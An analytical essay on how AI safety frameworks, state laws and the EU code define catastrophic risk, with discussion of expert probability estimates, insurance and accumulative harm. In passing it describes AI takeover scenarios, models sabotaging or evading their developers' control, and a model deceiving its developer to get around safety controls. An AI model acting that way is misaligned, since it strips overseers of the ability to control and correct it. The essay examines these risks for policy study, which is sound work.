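If only expected harm counts, a large enough disaster can outweigh any improbability. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks for a person's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The person thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger offers more. Unless the person's doubts grow as fast as the offer, some promise will be big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

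The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution. Suppose an official claims that a new rule has a one in a trillion chance of saving Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. That is 10,000 expected lives, about as many as a programme that prevents 1% of the world's road deaths saves in a year. Nobody could check the one-in-a-trillion estimate, and an official who wanted a larger expected benefit could change it to one in a billion.

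One way to keep very unlikely disasters from dominating the expected harm is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. This repeats the mistake of the drivers who left their seat belts undone because each trip was so safe. Any danger can be divided into pieces small enough to fall below the threshold. Another way is to limit how bad any outcome can be, but then further victims hardly count once a disaster is near the limit.

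A better response is to ask what evidence supports the probability. If someone can invent a one in a trillion chance that a rule prevents extinction, someone else can invent an equal chance that it causes extinction, and the two cancel out. They no longer cancel out when a known mechanism, a record of near misses or a tested model supports one claim over the other.

The objection is weak when applied to dangers near the break-even probability, which by construction equals the average person's chance of dying on the roads in a year. Few people think that chance is too small to justify wearing a seat belt. The objection is much stronger when applied to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. The strongest case for giving priority to catastrophe therefore relies on probabilities that are small but not tiny, and on harm to people who already exist.

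### Pricing a disaster without a record

Insurers face this problem when they have to price disasters that have not happened. After September 11, many people thought terrorism was impossible to insure against. Under a 2002 American law, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Insurers can set a price without knowing how large the worst losses could be, because taxpayers bear much of them. The government must later recover some of its costs through surcharges on insurance premiums.

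Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate the damage and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. Carpenter and colleagues explain that this "data call" began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The scenario gives exact coordinates and the length of the cloud outage. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

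In the exercise, insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens but not the chance that it will, and calculating expected harm requires both. The nuclear scenario has an expected cost of $240 million a year if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, but only $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government run a similar exercise for AI disasters. They expect critics to object that such a disaster could be global and set off others. They answer that the damage, such as that from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, would often resemble losses that insurers already know how to estimate. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a trial would be cheap. They also think that underwriters would make people less alarmed about the least plausible scenarios. That benefit is doubtful if the insurers estimate only the size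 of losses, because a disaster can be both very costly and very unlikely.

An earlier and more theoretical version of the idea does include probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. One team would write detailed scenarios, moving disasters from the third group into the second. A separate team of underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each, because people who have invented a disaster may be too ready to believe in it.

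Details can mislead people about how likely a scenario is, because each added detail makes the scenario less probable but can also make it more convincing. In the 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman found that people rated a flood caused by a California earthquake as more likely than a flood from any cause in North America.

Others hope to estimate the probability from records or markets. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. This would help with common losses, but it would help with catastrophes only if they arise in the same way as smaller incidents, so that their probability can be extrapolated from the smaller ones.

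AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but can lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors who would lose everything in the disaster and demand an extra 3% a year probably think its yearly chance is below 3%, because part of the interest rewards them for bearing the risk. A chance near 0.014% would be almost impossible to infer from such a price.

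Private insurance may also be too small for the worst cases. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure such disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create, but notes that no government could pay compensation after an existential catastrophe either. A bond investor has no reason to demand extra interest for the chance of extinction, because the money would be worthless afterward whether or not the bond paid out.

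## Where AI safety frameworks set the line for catastrophe

In the Treasury's exercise, insurers estimate how large a loss would be, but not how likely it is. Most AI safety frameworks similarly set a severity threshold, the minimum size of harm that brings a risk within the framework. The developer does not have to test for harm below the threshold under the framework, though that harm may still be illegal or covered by another company policy. Laws on frontier AI use severity thresholds too. Some rules also require the harm to come from a single incident, or to be sudden or impossible to put right.

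### What company frameworks count

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework in February 2026 and four more versions by July. In early December, it still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do. One covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Another covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. The sabotage itself need not hurt anyone and might go unnoticed.

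The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To fall within the framework, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

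This definition may soon change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model, Astra, the first to reach the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a numerical threshold. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework had no number either, but much like OpenAI's last condition, it required a catastrophic outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or that there would be no feasible way to remedy it. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026, so a text from 2025 is weak evidence of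 what a company does now, and Meta's condition may no longer apply.

Frameworks often define their thresholds without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. A framework with a fixed list of dangers can therefore miss a very large harm that is not on the list.

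### What the laws count

California's Senate Bill 53, known as SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
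- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

Either result must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

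If Hazards A and B both came from a model doing one of these things, SB 53 would cover B's single disaster but not A's scattered deaths, although the two hazards have the same expected harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary of the amended act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the same figures and the same single-incident condition. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York and California now share one definition.

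Lawmakers in both states had started with a higher casualty threshold. In July 2025 a committee analysis for the California State Assembly described a draft that set it at more than 100 people, and by September the Assembly was considering a bill that set it at more than 50. New York's threshold was 100 or more deaths when the governor signed the first version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The $1 billion figure stayed the same.

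By the usual standards of cost-benefit analysis, these definitions set a higher threshold for financial losses than for deaths. At $10 million per life, the top of the range that American regulators have typically used, 50 deaths represent a loss of $500 million, half of what the laws require for property damage. The gap is wider in OpenAI's definition, where 2,000 deaths would represent a loss of $20 billion but economic damage must reach at least $200 billion.

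None of these thresholds includes a probability. Britain's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and OpenAI requires only that it be plausible. Developers can therefore decide that a risk is covered by the rules without estimating its expected harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code concerns "systemic risk", which doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. A risk is systemic if it arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Developers also consider how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse, but a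 slow or reversible harm can still qualify.

| Framework or law | Minimum harm | Single incident required? | Sudden or irreversible harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | No | Not in general |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes, one or the other |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No figure | No | No |
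| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No | Yes, "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | No figure | No | No, but both are considerations |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Where the laws resemble the company frameworks, lawmakers may therefore have adopted the companies' approach rather than reached the same conclusion independently.

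### A million thefts of $1,500

If an AI agent acting without human oversight stole $1,500 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $1.5 billion in total. That exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage, but each theft falls far below it. If every theft is a separate incident, the danger of these thefts is not a catastrophic risk under the law, although the danger of a single $1.5 billion theft from a bank would be.

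A court might instead treat all the thefts as one incident, since SB 53 does not define the term. That would be easier to argue if the agent used one software flaw to empty a million accounts overnight than if thousands of copies of a model committed unrelated frauds over a year. Stefánsson's speed limit example raises the same difficulty, because 155 scattered deaths might count as the outcome of one decision. A law that covered any "course of conduct", as well as single incidents, would apply to the thefts more clearly.

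SB 53 counts theft only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used the model to write convincing messages and then took the money themselves, the theft provision would not apply, however much they stole.

Under OpenAI's definition, the million thefts are not severe harm because the total is too small. The definition does not require the damage to come from a single incident, but $1.5 billion is less than 1% of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. The agent would have to rob more than 133 million people to cause that much damage. The thefts could then qualify as severe harm, but would still have to meet the other four criteria.

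Meta's 2025 framework listed widespread economic damage to people or companies through large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome, without requiring any single fraud to be large. It also included a condition about sudden or irremediable harm, so such a condition does not rule out outcomes made up of many small losses.

### Harm that is too slow

A requirement that harm come from a single incident excludes harm spread across many small incidents, even if they all happen within a week. If the harm must instead be immediate or irreversible, the definition excludes harm that develops slowly enough for people to correct it. The same hazard can meet one requirement but not the other.

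Suppose terrorists use expert-level help from a model to release a chemical weapon. The weapon kills nobody at first but would cause 5,000 fatal cancers over the next 20 years if nobody intervened. This risk is catastrophic under California's SB 53, because all the deaths would come from one incident and the law sets no time limit for them.

Under OpenAI's criteria, the harm from a chemical that kills people years after they breathe it is irreversible from the first day if doctors can do nothing for those exposed. If screening and treatment could save most of the victims, the harm is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, and the risk could fall outside the framework.

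Every death is irreversible, so a literal reading of "irreversible" would include any slow hazard that kills enough people and exclude only losses other than deaths. Meta's "irremediable" is clearer because it concerns whether people could still stop or repair the harm after it had begun.

Some possible harms from AI fail both tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes gradually accumulating effects on employment and education. These effects could not be traced to a single incident, and governments may have years to respond. SB 53 would not cover them even if California removed the single-incident condition, because the law counts only deaths, serious injuries and lost or damaged property. Critics who write about accumulative risk, which builds up through many AI uses that are not serious on their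 own, object to such omissions.

### Rules that reach scattered harm

The EU code goes furthest towards covering such effects. Developers who follow it must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination and risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. These harms usually affect people one at a time, but they are systemic because of how many people they could reach.

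However, the code requires developers to assess only four of these risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For the others, developers first decide whether the risk from their own model is systemic. A developer could consider discrimination, conclude that it does not meet the definition of systemic risk, and assess it no further.

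Manipulation is a partial exception to the usual focus on single disasters, because a model might influence people over many separate conversations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, but the resulting harm must still be severe.

SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for reporting accidents than for defining catastrophic risk. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state, which includes losing control of a frontier model in a way that injures even one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, even if nobody is injured, when its behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. These rules make sense if small accidents have signal value. They would cover the million thefts only if the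 thefts showed that the developer had lost control and somebody was hurt.

Companies can respond to such warnings without waiting for a law. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. eWeek reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Neither development had reached the severity threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold determines which disasters OpenAI tries to prevent, but much smaller events can affect how likely the company thinks those disasters are.

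### Why developers draw the line there

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It seems to worry that a framework covering every harm would distract staff from the few that could kill thousands. This is a reason to require a large total harm, but it does not explain why the harm must also be immediate or irreversible, since a slow harm can be just as large.

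Qiao and colleagues suggest a reason for treating slow harms differently. They recommend prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For effects that accumulate gradually, they recommend continued monitoring and early adjustment, because there is more time to intervene. They reserve testing before release, with danger thresholds set in advance, for harms that may be widespread and difficult to reverse. On this view, slow harms need a different framework from one built around such tests. The argument works only if someone does the monitoring and the harm can still be corrected when it becomes visible.

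*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a point about learning similar to Wiener's. Airlines and nuclear operators improved their safety practices by studying accidents, but AI developers may not get that chance after a global or irreversible disaster. They can study cases of fraud or discrimination as they occur, if someone records them.

Anthropic gives a more practical reason. It wants its policy to stay focused on the most important measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises, rather than expand to cover every obligation the company has. It handles other concerns through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and through research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic has also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyberattacks, which are not in the main policy's table of thresholds.

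OpenAI similarly has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, explains how its practices align with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for the two documents to define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore set its own priorities using a different definition from the one it uses to comply with the law.

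OpenAI moved persuasion below the line in 2025. The first version of its framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a category of danger, but the company removed it in the revision on the ground that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns persuasion to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and to limits on use and investigations of misuse.

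The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. The old framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz accepts that society may have to respond to many problems of persuasion, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The disagreement is partly about which kind of persuasion is meant. OpenAI's reasoning fits slightly misleading political messages well, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might cause severe harm very quickly.

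Moving a risk to another policy can change how closely outsiders can follow it. Anthropic promises to publish a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months, explaining what it has done about each and whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining danger. In some cases it must also obtain an outside review. The policy includes no such promise for the harms it leaves to the Usage Policy. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but that penalty gives them no reason to act on a risk the frameworks leave out.

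## Whether the focus on AI catastrophe is a bias

Some critics see the AI companies' focus on catastrophe as another case of dread. On this view, developers who prepare for an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic resemble the Americans who stopped flying after September 11, and the chronic harms outside their frameworks resemble the extra road deaths. The charge has three premises:

1. Frontier safety frameworks give catastrophe more weight than its expected harm warrants.
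2. They do so because of dread.
3. The focus on catastrophe takes attention away from chronic harms.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Dread might have led developers to focus on a danger that deserves all the weight they give it. They might also have judged that danger correctly while leaving nobody to address chronic harms. The focus would be a bias in the narrow sense only if it rested on a mistaken belief about the danger's probability or size.

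### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

A yearly extinction risk of about 0.014% would mean as many expected deaths as occur on the world's roads. Several prominent estimates from 2026 are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself.

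Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, has estimated the chance of a different outcome, an AI takeover. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the chance over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance over three years near 50%, assuming that the companies take no proactive steps.

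An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if a takeover killed only one person in 100 on average, a 10% chance of one in the coming year would mean about 8.3 million expected deaths, seven times the number of people killed on the world's roads each year.

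Many AI researchers share their concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

### Why sceptics distrust the numbers

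The psychologist Steven Pinker has called estimates of the odds of AI catastrophe "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the argument in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers can use physics and their observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often larger ones occur. Forecasters have neither past cases nor a reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so they must rely on judgment alone.

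Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events such as elections, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

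A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show who is right about the risk of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two predict different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule.

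Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can be a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. This might explain why Hubinger and Christiano do not fit Sjöberg's claim that experts play down the risks they manage.

The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and counts 8.3 billion deaths if extinction occurs.

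| Estimate of extinction from AI | Expected deaths per year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% by 2100 | 400,000 | a third |
| AI experts' median, 3% by 2100 | 3.2 million | 2.7 times |
| Upper quartile of AI experts, 12% by 2100 | 13 million | 11 times |
| Hubinger, over 10% within a decade | over 83 million | over 70 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor show that these figures are unreliable, but they could be too low as well as too high. Hubinger's figure would have to be at least 70 times too high for expected deaths from AI to fall to the level of road deaths. The superforecasters' median would have to be only three times too low for expected deaths to reach that level. That median is also four years old. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's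 and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10% chance of catastrophe over a few decades would make it a top priority for society, so they dispute the probability rather than the importance of catastrophe. They limit their objection to public policy, because a government must justify its restrictions to people who reject the forecast. They allow that forecasts may be useful to companies. Their argument therefore applies more to laws like California's SB 53 than to a developer's own framework.

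In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the same two authors predict that AI will transform the economy over decades while people remain in control. They give no probabilities for this prediction, so it cannot show that the expected harm of a catastrophe is small. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that policymakers cannot set aside a category of "speculative" risks. The reply is right on this point, because weak evidence makes a probability uncertain without making it low.

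### Whether research on rare events applies to a 10% chance

Much of the research on dread and catastrophe concerns very unlikely events. People can overweight a one in a million chance by a factor of thousands, but they cannot overweight a 10% chance by more than a factor of ten, because no probability exceeds 100%. Pascal's mugging also does not arise at 10%, because people can take a 10% chance of extinction seriously without counting astronomical numbers of future lives. Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is ten times the chance American motorists once had of dying in a crash over 50 years of driving.

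Some of the research still applies, but it suggests that people may give AI catastrophe too little weight. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, the same as for Hazard B, and people who learn from experience tend to underweight such a hazard. An event with a 10% chance within one year, as in Christiano's estimate, would not ordinarily be called rare.

People can also interpret the same probability differently. Axios notes that in an AI laboratory, "10%" may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. If Hubinger's 10% only expresses ignorance, multiplying it by 8.3 billion gives a false impression of precision. But someone who cannot rule out such a danger still has a reason to prepare for it.

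The right comparison for judging whether frameworks overweight catastrophe is with the chronic harms of AI, not with road deaths. At Hubinger's estimate, those harms would have to be as bad as 83 million deaths a year to match the risk of catastrophe, which is more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. At the superforecasters' median, they would have to be as bad as only 400,000 deaths a year, and they conceivably are once one includes injuries, mental illness, discrimination and stolen savings. The claim that frameworks overweight catastrophe is therefore very hard to defend at the higher estimates but quite plausible at the lowest.

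Even a high probability of catastrophe does not justify every item in a framework. Hubinger and Christiano are mostly concerned about losing control of superintelligent systems, so their estimates are little help in deciding how much to spend on guarding against chemical weapons. A framework's benefit also depends on whether it lowers the risk. Lowering a 10% chance of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point would save 830,000 expected lives over a decade, about seven times as many as preventing 1% of the world's road deaths, but a framework might not achieve any reduction. Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

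### Whether dread is the cause

Stories of AI catastrophe are vivid. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes an ending from "AI 2027", a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. In it, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Such details can make a story more convincing but less probable. A takeover as Christiano defines it would also be uncontrollable and might kill huge numbers of people, so it would probably score high on dread in a psychometric survey.

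Surveys have found that the public worries more about everyday harms from AI than about extinction, the opposite of what one would expect if dread determined what people worried about. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that respondents in the United States and Britain were much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

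The availability heuristic may explain part of this. People can easily picture losing a job or a child coming to harm, but nobody has seen an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues report that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. The heuristic leads people to overestimate deaths from fires, and it could also lead them to overestimate some present harms of AI.

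This evidence is limited because a message can frighten people without moving them to act, particularly if they think they can do nothing about the danger. The public mood may also have changed. Axios reports that in September 2026 a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views and set off an online panic about extinction. But Axios also reports that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before that.

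Dread could influence the developers who write safety frameworks even if it has little influence on voters, because people who think about AI takeovers every working day may find a takeover far easier to imagine than other people do.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball suggests a different cause, describing AI doom as a story that the industry has imposed. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. His reply makes it less likely that marketing is the whole explanation, but the leaders' early warnings could have come from sincere dread as easily as from good evidence.

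Even if dread causes people to believe that the risk from AI is high, the belief could still be true. A nightmare about fire does not change the chance that a homeowner's house will burn. But dread can make the belief weaker evidence of danger. If an expert would have said "10%" whether or not the danger was real, other people should learn nothing from that figure. They should then look for other evidence, such as tests of what models do, instead of concluding that the danger does not exist.

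### Whether catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Critics have often argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

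The experiments are large and test the claim directly, at least as a claim about public opinion. Narayanan, who once found the distraction argument persuasive, has since said publicly that he was wrong. But the experiments measured concern, and people can become more concerned about several dangers at once. Companies have limited engineering time and legislatures have limited days in session, so time they spend on one problem is unavailable for another.

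There is less direct evidence about money, staff and law. In autumn 2023, after months of prominent warnings about extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present effects. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that week, however, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. These examples suggest that the warnings did not push present harms off the agenda, but nobody knows how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings.

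In the United States, inaction may be a bigger problem than competition between causes. In mid-2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency rules. They favour improving society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better computer security in hospitals, for instance, would help against both a major cyberattack and the many small ones, so spending on such measures to prevent catastrophe would also reduce chronic harm.

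OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, which is the clearest case of a focus on severe harm pushing a more diffuse harm out of a framework. Persuasion may have received just as much attention under OpenAI's other policies, though. Checking this would require knowing how many people worked on persuasion, and with what authority, before and after the change.

### Harm that builds up

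The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has challenged the assumption that an AI catastrophe has to be sudden. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk differs from an ordinary chronic harm because the separate harms can make one another worse.

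Chronic harms can make catastrophes more likely. Suppose that a political crisis destroys a democracy only if the courts, the press and the civil service all fail, and that each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance of collapse is then 1 in 1,000 per crisis. If years of fraud, fake evidence and overreliance on AI raise each institution's chance of failing to 20%, the chance of collapse rises to 8 in 1,000. At 30%, it is 27 in 1,000, so tripling each institution's chance of failing makes collapse 27 times as likely. Anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes therefore has a reason to care about this gradual weakening, and a framework that excludes it is open to criticism even on its own terms.

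Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea to everyday use of AI. Their "trajectory neglect thesis" is that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so an evaluator who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them.

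Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. No striking event draws attention to it. Its cause is often unclear, since a person may use an assistant because they are lonely, become lonelier because they use it, or both. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must decide which outcome to follow, for how long and compared with what.

The measurement problem can be severe even when the total harm is large. Suppose that 100 million people use an assistant, and that it raises their yearly chance of a serious mental breakdown from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The assistant would cause 10,000 extra breakdowns a year. Researchers would have to follow about 1.6 million users and 1.6 million otherwise similar non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer could run every test in its framework without detecting the increase.

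The thesis is more modest than its name suggests. Li and colleagues do not rank accumulative risks above existential ones or assume that the two are equally severe. They also do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful in general, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They use social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, not as proof that AI has the same effects. The evidence on social media is itself mixed. In one study they cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest.

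There is a good case that current tests could miss accumulative harm. Showing that developers have underestimated this harm would also require an estimate of the actual harm to compare with their beliefs. Without that estimate, a bias is plausible but has not been established.

### Whether other policies cover chronic harms

Developers can reply that a safety framework was not meant to cover every harm, since their usage rules and other policies deal with the rest. Similarly, a hospital can have an emergency plan for fires and mass casualties without neglecting diabetes.

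This defence works best when someone has broken a rule and somebody else can complain. If criminals use a model for fraud, the developer can close their accounts and the police can investigate. If a bank's AI system discriminates against loan applicants, they may be able to sue under existing law. Someone can be responsible for these harms even if neither the developer's framework nor SB 53 covers them.

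It works much less well for the kind of harm Li and colleagues describe. The user who grows more distrustful has not misused the assistant, and no single answer violates a policy, so a team that looks for violations will not find any. To cover such a harm, a company would have to decide what outcome counts as bad, follow users over time with their informed consent, and give someone the authority to change the product if the results were worrying, not just state that another team handles "societal impacts."

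Outsiders also need some way to check the claim that other policies cover chronic harms, but Anthropic promises regular public reports only on catastrophic risks. Until companies publish comparable information about other harms, outsiders have to take that claim largely on trust. Governments are not an obvious substitute. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want ordinary institutions to deal with most AI risks, call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

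### What recent incidents reveal

Incidents in 2026 give some evidence about how well developers control and protect their systems. Around the time of Hubinger's warning, Anthropic disclosed a fourth "cybersecurity" incident involving its model Claude, which had happened roughly eight months earlier, in January, according to Manx Radio. Constantin reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

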